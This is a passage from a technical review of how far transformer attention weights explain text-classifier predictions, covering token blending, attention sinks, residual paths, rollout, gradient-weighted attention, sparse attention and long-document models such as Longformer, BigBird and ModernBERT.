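Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much BERT blends information from different tokens. For each position and layer, they computed how strongly the vector at that position responds to a small change in each input token's embedding, then divided each response by the total for all tokens. The median share of the token that started at the position fell from 30.6 per cent after the first layer to 14.4 per cent after layer 6 and 10.7 per cent after layer 12. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the original one at 30 per cent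 of positions.

The same paper also found that a learned linear map could recover 93 per cent of tokens from their last-layer vectors. This does not by itself justify highlighting the original token according to the attention weight, because a vector can reveal which token started at its position and still consist mostly of information from other tokens. Most of the blending was local, with the nearest neighbours contributing most on average at every depth, so a misplaced highlight may often be only a few words off. That would matter less to someone looking for the relevant passage than to an auditor checking whether a classifier used the word "she".

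*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) found similar blending in small text classifiers. It scored how widely the influence on each hidden vector spreads over the input, from 0 when it comes from a single token to 1 when it comes from all tokens equally. The standard transformer scored 0.76 on IMDB reviews, 0.73 on film review sentences and 0.48 on newsgroup posts. In all the paper's models, attention weights agreed noticeably better with the importance of the hidden vectors than with the importance of the input tokens. The weights may therefore be a reasonable guide to which positions a layer used but a poor guide to which words the prediction depended on.

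### Large weights on short vectors

An attention head sums value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight, so a large weight on a very short vector adds little. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.4, which is five times as long.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring these lengths. They wrote a head's output as

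$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O ,$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix $W^O$, and took the length $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$ as the contribution of position $j$. They then ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The classification token, the separator and punctuation had remarkably large weights, but their contributions were generally small because their vectors were short. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. For ordinary words it was close to zero (−0.06).

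Rarer words also had longer value vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length, while the attention weights showed almost no relation to frequency (0.06). BERT thus appears to discount common words mainly through their value vectors, and highlighting words by attention weight doesn't show this.

Empty tokens may get large weights because a head's weights must sum to one, even when the head has nothing to add to a position. Clark and colleagues (2019) suggested that BERT's heads put their weight on the separator in such cases, and the short vectors support this idea. More recent work calls such tokens "attention sinks". The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines them as tokens that attract much attention but carry little meaning, and gives the start token of a language model and background patches in an image as examples.

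A simple bound explains why a sink leaves the computation almost unchanged. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which studies sinks in language models that generate text by diffusion, derives it from the triangle inequality:

$$\|o_i\| \le \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\|v_j\| .$$

If most of the weight falls on short value vectors, the head's output is short too. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) considers the extreme case in which one position gets all the weight. The head then outputs that position's value vector, so it adds nothing only if this vector is zero. The researchers also trained a single head to return nothing for flagged tokens and to reproduce all the others, and it developed a sink whose value vector shrank towards zero.

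A sink may still affect the output even though it adds almost nothing to the weighted sum of value vectors. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that value vectors at the sink are 3 to 10 times shorter than typical ones in the same head and point slightly away from them. It interprets this as a learned subtraction, not a pure absence of output. A sink also takes weight away from other tokens. Without it, the softmax would divide the same total among the remaining positions, and their contributions would grow.

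Software can leave the special tokens out of a highlight, which removes the most obvious sinks. But commas, full stops and common words are part of the text, and their weights are still misleading.

### What bypasses the weights

The attention weights leave out the old vector that the residual connection adds back at each position. How much this matters depends on the relative lengths of the old vector and the heads' output, which Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured. They split the vector that leaves the attention half of a layer into a part from other positions and a part from the position itself, and defined a mixing ratio:

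$$r_i = \frac{\|\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}}\|}{\|\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}}\| + \|\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow i}\|} .$$

The table gives the average ratio, in per cent, under increasingly complete accounts of the layer.

| What the estimate includes | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Lengths of the weighted vectors | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Weights, assuming that half of every vector takes the residual path | 48.6 | 47.9 |
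| Lengths, with the actual residual vector | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Lengths, with the residual vector and layer normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

Going by the attention weights alone, nearly all of a position's new vector comes from other positions, but that share falls below a fifth once the residual connection and normalisation are included. If the classification token behaves like the average position, most of its final vector was already in place before the last layer, and the last layer's weights apply only to what was added there. These averages come from models that had not been fine-tuned for classification, so the ratio for the classification token in a fine-tuned model could be quite different.

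The mixing ratio of 19 per cent and Brunner and colleagues' finding that a token accounts for only 31 per cent of its own position after one layer come from different measures. Brunner and colleagues added up the separate influences of all other tokens, while the mixing ratio uses the length of their combined vector, in which opposing influences cancel. Small amounts of mixing also accumulate, so light mixing in each layer does not justify treating a late position as a single word. If a position kept 81 per cent of itself in every layer and none of the rest came back, about 8 per cent would remain after twelve layers.

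The second half of each layer, the feed-forward network, changes every position's vector without using the attention weights. It doesn't mix in new tokens, but it can amplify one token's contribution to a vector and suppress another's. It can also respond to combinations of tokens. Once attention has combined "not" and "dull" in one vector, the network may produce a signal for approval that neither word would have produced alone. The attention weights don't show how to divide that signal between the two words. Kobayashi and colleagues left the feed-forward networks out of their analysis, so even their fullest account covers only half of each layer.

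### Different weights, identical output

Jain and Wallace found alternative attention weights that left a prediction almost unchanged. In a transformer, one can often change a head's weights without changing its output at all, so every later layer receives the same input.

Consider one position that attends to $k$ positions, each with a value vector of $d$ numbers. The head's output is $o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$. Add a small change $\delta_j$ to each weight. The output stays the same if

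$$\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0 ,$$

which is $d$ equations, one for each coordinate. The weights still sum to one if $\sum_j \delta_j = 0$, which is one equation more. There are $k$ unknowns and $d + 1$ linear equations, so the weights can vary in at least $k - d - 1$ independent directions. They must also stay positive. The softmax never returns exactly zero, so each weight can fall a little, and a small enough step in any of these directions is allowed.

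The earlier invented example has three words and one score per word, so $k = 3$ and $d = 1$. Its attention weights can therefore vary in at least one direction without changing the output.

A head in BERT has value vectors of 64 numbers. For texts of up to 65 tokens, the formula guarantees no freedom, and for the full 512 tokens it guarantees 447 directions. The problem therefore grows with the length of the text. Brunner and colleagues, who proved the result, propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect. If $T$ contains the transformed value vectors as rows, they subtract from the attention matrix $A$ its projection onto the null space of $T$, the set of all changes that $T$ turns into zero:

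$$A^{\perp} = A - \mathrm{Projection}_{\mathrm{LN}(T)}\,A .$$

The result, called effective attention, matches the original weights in texts shorter than 64 tokens and correlates less with them as texts get longer. The peak on the separator token in BERT's middle layers disappears. However, some effective weights can be negative, and they need not sum to one, so they can't be read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that returns proper distributions.

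Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that the proof does not account for how a head computes its weights. Each score is the product of a query and a key, which usually have 64 numbers each, so the head's matrix of scores can have a rank of at most 64. Many alternative weights would need a matrix of higher rank. To test this, they trained a one-layer sentiment classifier on IMDB and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each review in a sample of reviews 66 to 128 tokens long. All of these sets gave the right output but needed scores that the head could not have computed. This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights that no model would produce.

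The experiment tried only random alternatives, so it does not rule out others that a head could reach. Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider ordinary attention weights prone to non-uniqueness. They suggest using shorter keys, or value vectors with at least as many numbers as the text has tokens. With value vectors of 512 numbers, the null space in their IMDB classifier was empty up to about 380 tokens, and accuracy was 0.877, against 0.803 for the usual design with keys of the same size. These were one-layer models trained from scratch, so the effect on a large pretrained model is unknown.

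As Wiegreffe and Pinter argued, the existence of other weights does not make the actual ones false. But in a long text, part of the pattern seen when those weights are highlighted has no effect on the head's output. Making the weights unique would also not change the blending, the short vectors or the residual path.

### Following the weights down to the words

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct for blending with two methods that use only the attention weights. Attention rollout averages the heads of each layer into one matrix $W^{(\ell)}$, mixes it equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual path, and multiplies the results from the last layer down to the first:

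$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)} .$$

The classification token's row of $R$ then gives one score per input token. Each score is the sum, over all paths from that token to the final vector, of the product of the weights along the path. In the toy model, the same calculation without the identity matrix gave token 4 a score of one third.

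Including the residual path changes the ranking. After the first layer, two thirds of position 3 now comes from its own token and a sixth from each neighbour. Of what the classification token collects from the text, 40 per cent comes from token 3, 27 per cent from token 5 and 17 per cent from token 4. Token 4 ranks first only if the residual path in the first layer carries less than about 18 per cent. The ranking therefore depends on the residual share, which rollout assumes is one half. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this assumption overstates the mixing in BERT by a factor of about two and a half.

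Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. For each input token, a standard algorithm finds the largest flow the network could carry between that token and the final vector. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the toy model without residual connections, token 4 can receive a third through position 3 and another third through position 5, so it scores two thirds. Tokens 2, 3, 5 and 6 score one third each. The method calculates each score separately, so the scores don't add up to one.

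Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that reads the beginning of a sentence and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. They used rank correlation to compare the scores with gradients and with blank-out, a form of leave-one-out that replaces one token at a time with an "unknown" token. For a compact version of BERT that classifies the sentiment of film review sentences, they compared the scores with gradients in the same way.

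| Importance score | Verb task, blank-out | Verb task, gradients | Sentiment, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer weights | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

On the verb task, rollout more than doubled the agreement with blank-out, but the raw first-layer weights already reached 0.69 with blank-out and 0.53 with gradients. Each position in that layer still holds a single token, so this agreement fits the blending explanation but leaves little for rollout to add. On the sentiment task, which is closer to what most text classifiers do, neither method agreed usefully with gradients, though that comparison used only 100 sentences. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because both methods rely on simplifying assumptions.

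Flow also requires a lot of computation. The amount grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so a document eight times as long needs about 4,000 times as much, compared with 64 times for rollout. *AtMan* (2023) ruled out flow for large language models for this reason.

Rollout also gives a sink full credit for its weight, because its calculation leaves out value vectors. It returns the same scores whichever label is being explained, so the highlight for "positive" on "The film was not dull" would be identical to the highlight for "negative". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) acknowledges this, but defends rollout as reflecting how a transformer routes information more closely than gradient-based methods do. Reflecting the routing more closely does not establish what the label depended on, which is what a highlight is supposed to show.

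Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, identify a problem that can grow with depth. Every row of $R$ is a set of shares that sums to one. Let $\kappa$ be half the largest total difference between any two rows. If there are $n$ positions and $v$ is the average row, then for every position $i$

$$\sum_j |R_{ij} - v_j| \le 2\,\frac{n-1}{n}\,\kappa .$$

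When $\kappa$ is small, all rows are nearly the same, so the classification token's row hardly differs from any other. In transformers trained to predict a person's age from blood measurements, $\kappa$ fell as layers were added. The resulting scores agreed with an established attribution method on some of the top variables, but only weakly over the whole ranking. These models processed tables of measurements, and text classifiers may behave differently. Biccari and colleagues use rollout to diagnose how attention spreads information, and say explicitly that it is not a faithful explanation of the model.

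### Scores from vector lengths

Measuring the length $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$ addresses the problem of short vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this measure in a German–English translation model, where earlier researchers had found that attention weights matched words with their translations poorly. Vector lengths matched them clearly better. Their later version also covers the residual path and layer normalisation, without assuming how much each path contributes.

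Both versions describe one layer at a time, so the blending of tokens in the layers below remains a problem. Length also does not capture direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, yet both get high scores, and a long vector may not affect the label if the rest of the model does not use its direction. Like rollout scores, these scores are the same for every label.

### Gradient-weighted attention

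Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, tie the scores to a chosen label. Their method starts at the output with a relevance of 1 for that label and 0 for all others. It passes this relevance backwards through the whole network, including the feed-forward layers, under rules that keep the total constant. Every attention weight in layer $\ell$ thereby receives a relevance, collected in $R^{(\ell)}$. The method also computes the gradient $\nabla A^{(\ell)}$, which measures how the label's score would respond to a slight increase in each weight. It then combines the two and multiplies the layers together as rollout does:

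$$\bar{A}^{(\ell)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big(\nabla A^{(\ell)} \odot R^{(\ell)}\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(L)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(1)} .$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, the plus sign sets negative products to zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads. The classification token's row of $C$ gives the importance scores.

The gradient corrects for more than the choice of label. Since a head's output is $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, the chain rule gives

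$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = v_j \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_i}$$

for the label's score $y$. A short value vector produces a small gradient, and so does a long one that points in a direction the later layers ignore. A sink with a large weight and a nearly zero vector therefore gets a low score.

Most of the evidence for the method comes from images. Chefer and colleagues masked between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures and measured the area under a vision transformer's accuracy curve. If an explanation is good, accuracy should fall sharply when the highest-scoring pixels are masked first and stay high when the lowest-scoring pixels are masked first.

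| Importance score | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer weights | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 17.03 | 54.16 |

The improvement over rollout is modest, particularly in the second column. A version that used only the last layer, without multiplying across layers, scored 18.01 and 52.43. Most of the gain over plain attention therefore came from the gradients and relevance rather than from tracing the blend back through the layers.

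Chefer and colleagues tested their method on text using BERT and the film reviews in DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark. They took the 10 to 80 highest-scoring tokens and measured their overlap with the passages people had marked. Their method did better than all the others throughout that range. This overlap is a test of plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues' comparison of attention with LIME on such reviews shows why it is weak evidence of faithfulness.

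The method also discards every negative product. In a positive review with one harsh sentence, words that pulled the prediction towards "negative" may go unmarked, so a reader cannot tell them from words that had no effect. A gradient also describes the response to a tiny change in a weight, whereas deleting a word is a large change.

*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) extended the approach to models that combine text with images and to models with a separate encoder and decoder. Newer variants focus on vision. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight each head in a rollout. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (Cui, Fan and Chen, 2026) steers the direction of the gradient to obtain more detailed maps of an image.

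Chefer and colleagues did not compare their scores with methods that remove parts of the input and rerun the model. They considered such methods intuitive but too slow for their experiments, and thought it unclear how to apply them correctly to text, which consists of separate tokens.

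## Sparse weights: does attending to fewer positions make the reasons clearer?

Rollout and gradient-weighted attention compute scores from a trained model's attention weights. Another approach changes how the model produces those weights, so that many are exactly zero and a highlight marks only a few words.

Researchers use the term "sparse attention" both for sparse weights and for the method in Longformer and BigBird. In those two models, a fixed rule prevents the model from computing most of the links between positions, which saves time and memory on long documents. A model with sparse weights still scores every position and only then gives many of them a weight of zero, so its appeal is mainly that the result looks easy to interpret.

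### How a weight becomes exactly zero

Softmax gives every position a positive weight, however low its score. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a function that can return exact zeros. Sparsemax takes the list of scores $z$ and finds the closest list of weights,

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z) = \arg\min_{p \in \Delta} \|p - z\|^2 ,$$

where $\Delta$ contains every list of non-negative numbers that sum to one. To compute it, the model subtracts the same threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero. It chooses $\tau$ so that what remains sums to one.

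For three positions with scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, the sparsemax threshold is 0.4, which leaves weights of 0.6, 0.4 and zero. Softmax would give the third position a weight of 0.18. Since no weight can exceed one, sparsemax always gives zero weight to a position whose score is at least one below the highest.

Sparsemax has no setting for how sparse the weights should be, so later researchers added one. Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, introduced sparsegen, which in its simplest form is

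$$\arg\min_{p \in \Delta} \|p - z\|^2 - \lambda \|p\|^2 , \qquad \lambda < 1 .$$

Expanding the squares shows that this equals sparsemax applied to $z/(1-\lambda)$. A larger $\lambda$ stretches the gaps between scores, so more positions fall below the threshold. Peters and colleagues (2019) proposed another adjustable family, entmax, which includes softmax and sparsemax. Its 1.5 version lies between them.

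| Function | Score 1.0 | Score 0.8 | Score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Sparsemax (sparsegen with λ = 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Sparsegen, λ = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Sparsegen, λ = 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Sparse attention gives some positions a weight of exactly zero, in the hope that the remaining positions are the reasons for the prediction. Exact zeros have two advantages over small weights. Nobody has to decide how many of the top words to highlight, because the words with nonzero weights are already a selection. A zero also prevents a vector of very large magnitude from affecting the output through a tiny weight, as happened in one of Pruthi and colleagues' models. But the zero excludes only the vector at that position, and information from the token that started there may have reached other positions in earlier layers.

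### Sparser weights and the importance of words

Meister and colleagues tested this idea on three of Jain and Wallace's datasets (IMDB, SST and the newsgroup posts), using a bidirectional LSTM and a small transformer with two layers and one head. They describe both models as having an attention layer that takes a weighted average of the encoder's vectors for the classifier, and their experiments vary the function that produces the weights. The softmax versions labelled between 79 and 91 per cent of the test texts correctly.

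They first compared softmax and sparsemax on how widely the influence on each of the encoder's vectors spreads over the input. Gradients give each of the $n$ tokens a share $g_i$ of that influence, and the spread is the normalised entropy of the shares, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_i g_i \log g_i .$$

The average IMDB review is 179 tokens long. At that length, a spread of 0.76 is equivalent to about 52 tokens with equal shares, and a spread of 0.72 to about 42.

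The table shows this spread, followed by Kendall's $\tau$ between the attention weights and two measures of how much each input token mattered to the prediction. Each cell gives the softmax value first and the sparsemax value second.

| Model and dataset | Spread of influence on a vector | Attention and gradients | Attention and leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDB | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.36 / 0.31 | 0.31 / 0.25 |
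| LSTM, newsgroups | 0.75 / 0.68 | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.17 / 0.23 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.25 / 0.45 | 0.35 / 0.34 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.44 | 0.20 / 0.21 |
| Transformer, newsgroups | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.54 / 0.47 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.73 / 0.63 | 0.72 / 0.67 | 0.33 / 0.30 |

The spread is high with either function, so a short list of positions does not translate into a short list of words.

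Sparsemax made the weights a better guide to the importance of the encoder's vectors. In the LSTM on IMDB, the correlation between attention and the vectors' gradient-based importance rose from 0.77 to 0.98. Part of this rise is automatic. Removing a vector with zero weight from the average changes nothing, so its measured importance is also zero.

For the input tokens, Meister and colleagues found the reverse. When they raised $\lambda$ on IMDB, attention correlated less with input importance, and they suggest that sparsity may make attention less faithful. The other datasets support this only in part. Going from softmax to sparsemax lowered seven of the twelve correlations with input importance and raised five. With leave-one-out, the more direct of the two importance measures, three fell and three rose.

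The choice of correlation measure also exaggerates the fall. Meister and colleagues used a version of Kendall's $\tau$ called $\tau$-b, which cannot reach 1 when one ranking has ties and the other has none. All positions with zero weight tie, whereas gradients and leave-one-out scores rarely do. If 20 tokens in a review of 179 have nonzero weights, the highest possible $\tau$-b is 0.46, even if those 20 are the most important tokens in the right order. Some of the decline on IMDB would therefore appear even if the selection were perfect, though it is unclear how much.

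### A discrepancy in the entropy result

Meister and colleagues also asked whether sparse weights make the prediction depend on fewer words. They computed each token's share of the influence on the output and took the entropy of those shares. It stayed high in every model and setting. They then correlated it with $\lambda$:

| Model | IMDB | Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.935 | −0.675 | −0.866 |
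| Transformer | −0.830 | −0.409 | −0.810 |

Meister and colleagues write that these negative numbers show that the entropy of input importance rises with sparsity. But by their definition, a larger $\lambda$ means sparser weights, and the algebra of sparsegen confirms this. A negative correlation then means that entropy falls as the weights get sparser, so the prediction depends on fewer words. The conference version has the same sentence, values and definition, and the appendix to the preprint does not resolve the conflict. Either the signs in the table or the sentence must be wrong.

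If the numbers are right, sparse weights concentrate a model's dependence on words somewhat, but the entropy remained high throughout. The words with nonzero weights are also not necessarily the ones the model depends on.

The same weakness affects a related suggestion by Meister and colleagues, that sparsity leads the encoder to distribute information across more of its vectors, which they compare to the effect of adversarial training. In their IMDB transformer, forcing the attention weights away from the originals cut accuracy from 89 to 71 per cent when the rest of the network stayed fixed. A network trained from scratch under similar pressure reached 87 per cent, presumably by storing the information elsewhere. If sparsity had the same effect, each vector should mix more tokens under sparsemax, but the measured spread fell in five of the six comparisons, mostly by less than one standard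 deviation.

Meister and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and conclude that people should not assume sparse attention is more interpretable until they have concrete reasons to. This is the paper's most cautious conclusion, and it does not depend on the disputed sentence. The data justify it but don't establish that sparsity makes attention less interpretable.

### Can someone guess the label from the selected words?

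Treviso and Martins (2020) reached a more favourable result a year earlier in *The Explanation Game*. They treat an explanation as a message from an explainer to a "layperson". The explainer picks words from the text, and the layperson, who sees only those words in no particular order, guesses the classifier's label. The score is the share of texts for which the guess matches. The layperson is a simple linear model in most of the experiments and a person in others.

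Their classifiers were recurrent networks with one attention layer, used on four text classification datasets and on SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the four text datasets, the accuracy of the sparsemax classifiers was within 0.3 percentage points of that of the softmax ones. The sparsemax classifiers selected an average of only 2.6 words for SST and 13 for IMDB.

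Given ten words chosen by softmax attention, the linear model agreed with the classifier on 93.1 per cent of IMDB reviews, compared with 86.3 per cent for words chosen by gradients and 67.3 per cent for random words. A removal method reached 92.2 per cent, but it also depended on attention, because it repeatedly zeroed the word with the highest attention weight and reran the classifier.

The advantage of sparse weights over softmax is much less clear. The match rate was higher with sparsemax than with softmax on SNLI (82.9 against 78.7 per cent) but lower on AG News (95.9 against 97.6). Treviso and Martins warn that these rates are comparable only between explanations of the same classifier, and the softmax and sparsemax models are different classifiers. They also report that the linear model guessed the true label more often with 1.5-entmax than with softmax on all five datasets, but by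 less than one point on four of them.

They then showed two annotators the words for a sample of 200 documents. For SNLI, the annotators also saw the whole second sentence. The last two columns give the percentage of guesses that matched the classifier's prediction.

| Words selected by | Average number of words (IMDB / SNLI) | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, highest scores | 5 / 4 | 73.50 | 65.75 |
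| Softmax, highest weights | 5 / 4 | 89.25 | 72.00 |
| Sparsemax, highest weights | 5 / 4 | 89.00 | 68.25 |
| Sparsemax, all nonzero weights | 12.8 / 8.0 | 87.75 | 72.25 |
| Explainer trained together with the linear model | 2.7 / 2.8 | 96.75 | 58.00 |

People did no better with sparsemax than with softmax on film reviews, even when they saw more than twice as many words. The experiment provides reasonable evidence that attention communicates a label better than gradients do, but only weak evidence that sparse attention does so better than ordinary attention.

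This score also measures something different from what Meister and colleagues measured. Whether a word helps someone guess the label depends on what the word usually indicates, and the classifier may have relied on something else, so Treviso and Martins call the score a criterion of plausibility. The best result on IMDB came from a separate explainer network trained to help the linear model guess correctly. Although this network was also trained to predict the classifier's internal vectors, its success at communicating the label does not show which words the classifier used.

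Treviso and Martins argue that sparse attention is more faithful by construction, because the part that selects the words also influences the decision. This holds for the encoder's vectors but not for the words themselves, because the recurrent encoder has already mixed the words together in those vectors.

The argument works better for models that select words first and pass only those to the classifier, although the unselected words can still influence the selection. Treviso and Martins compared two such designs, by Lei and colleagues (2016) and by Bastings and colleagues (2019). Both are harder to train because the selection involves random sampling, and both were less accurate than the attention models on SST, IMDB and Yelp. The design by Lei and colleagues lost between four and six points.

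### Sparse attention for tracing circuits

Recent work in mechanistic interpretability has revived sparse weights for a different purpose, to help find circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's parts that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. In an ordinary transformer, even a simple behaviour can involve dozens of heads, each linking many positions.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continue to train an existing language model so that it uses as few links as possible. They add a gate $A_{ij}$ to each link, which is open or closed at random, with a probability that depends on the query and the key:

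$$A_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's next-token prediction loss below a target. The gates act on ordinary softmax weights, which are not rescaled afterwards. A head can therefore add nothing to a position by closing all its gates, and does not need to put its weight on a separator.

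In GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, 0.22 per cent of the links stayed open, and the loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo, with 7 billion parameters, 0.44 per cent stayed open. To find circuits, Draye and colleagues replaced the activity of individual parts with zeros, averages or activity from an altered prompt, and measured how the preference for the right answer changed. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90 per cent of that preference in the sparse model, against 61 in the original. Across all tasks, the circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

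A circuit describes how information travels through the model, whereas an importance score measures how much the prediction depended on a word. For "The film was not dull", a circuit might include a head that carries "not" to the position of "dull", but the circuit alone would not show how much the prediction would change if "not" were missing. Draye and colleagues also measure a part's importance by intervening on it and observing the effect, rather than inferring it from the attention weight.

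Very sparse links might still improve highlights. Meister and colleagues' explanation for their results assumes that the encoder can freely mix tokens. The gates restrict mixing in every layer, which could keep each position closer to its original token. The circuit experiments used generative models and did not test whether their attention weights better match the effect of removing words. Attention is only half of each layer. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, made the feed-forward half sparse instead, in a small model trained on children's stories. With eight neurons active per layer at each position, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a prediction.

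Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations of what a model does. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, it is also unclear whether the mechanisms of models designed for interpretability can ever be fully understood.

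## How windows, global tokens and random links complicate the reading of attention

Models for long documents use the other kind of sparse attention, in which a rule limits the links a head computes. Their attention weights have all the faults described so far, and the rule adds new ones.

### The cost of full attention

In full attention, a head compares the query at each position with the key at every position, so it computes $n^2$ scores for a text of $n$ tokens. That is about 262,000 scores for 512 tokens, 16.8 million for 4,096 and 1.07 billion for 32,768.

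In *Big Bird*, Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020) estimated that the hardware and model sizes common at the time could handle roughly 512 tokens. Anyone with a longer document had to truncate it, or split it into pieces and combine the results. In *Longformer*, Beltagy, Peters and Cohan (2020) objected that both workarounds can lose information, for instance when a split separates two passages that make sense only together.

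### Longformer and BigBird

Longformer replaces full attention with a sliding window. With a window of $w = 512$, each token attends to itself and to the 256 tokens on either side, so the number of links in a document of $n$ tokens grows with $n \times w$ instead of $n^2$. Each layer can carry information another 256 tokens in either direction, so twelve layers can carry it at most 3,072 tokens each way. The classification token is at the beginning, so with windows alone the last thousand tokens of a 4,096-token document could not affect the label.

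Beltagy and colleagues added global tokens, which attend to every position and to which every position attends. The user chooses them to suit the task. In question answering they are the question tokens, and in classification only the classification token is global. *Lawformer* (2021), a model for long Chinese legal documents, uses the same design.

Longformer starts from RoBERTa's trained weights and accepts up to 4,096 tokens. On a small set of news articles labelled for extreme partisanship, many of them long, it reached an F1 of 94.8, against 87.4 for a RoBERTa model that processed the text in segments. On IMDB reviews, most of which fit into 512 tokens, its accuracy was 95.7 per cent, against 95.3 for the RoBERTa model.

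BigBird adds random links to the windows and global tokens. It works with blocks of tokens, because graphics processors are much faster at reading contiguous stretches of memory than at looking up scattered positions. In the version that Zaheer and colleagues used for classification, a block has 64 tokens, and each query block attends to:

- 2 global blocks (128 tokens)
- 3 window blocks, namely itself and its two neighbours (192 tokens)
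- 3 blocks drawn at random (192 tokens)

This gives 8 blocks, or 512 keys per query. Hugging Face's widely used library has the same block size and number of random blocks by default.

Each non-global token attends to 512 keys however long the text is, so the share of possible links that the model computes falls as the text grows. Zaheer and colleagues used up to 4,096 tokens, where 512 keys are 12.5 per cent of the text. At 32,768 tokens, the length in a later clinical application, they are 1.6 per cent. The 128 global tokens attend to every token, which raises the computed share of the whole attention matrix to about 1.9 per cent.

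| Model | Text length | Keys per ordinary query | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 512 | 512 | 100% |
| Longformer, one global token | 4,096 | 514 | 12.5% |
| BigBird | 4,096 | 512 | 12.5% |
| BigBird | 32,768 | 512 | 1.6% |

Zaheer and colleagues also tested random links and windows, separately and together, on texts of 512 tokens. On a question-answering benchmark, BERT scored 88.5, random links alone 83.0, windows alone 76.4, and the two together 85.1. They concluded that windows and random links are not enough without global tokens. A second version of BigBird, which drops the random links and adds up to several hundred extra global tokens, matched or beat the first on most of the question-answering tests.

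### Newer encoders

*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, an encoder for texts of up to 8,192 tokens, with 22 layers in the base model and 28 in the large one. Every third layer uses full attention. In the other layers, which are local, each token attends only to a window of 128 tokens, about 64 on either side. At the maximum length, a local layer computes 1.6 per cent of the links, the same share as BigBird at 32,768 tokens, but the full layers raise the average across all layers to roughly a third.

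*Clinical ModernBERT* (2025) applies the design to biomedical and clinical documents at the full 8,192 tokens, and *BMFM-DNA* (2025) applies it to DNA sequences with the same window and the same spacing of full-attention layers.

ModernBERT has no token that is global in every layer. In a local layer, the classification token attends only to the first 64 or so tokens of the document. A highlight based on that layer would cover only the opening sentences, whatever the label depended on. An average over all layers would favour the opening for the same reason.

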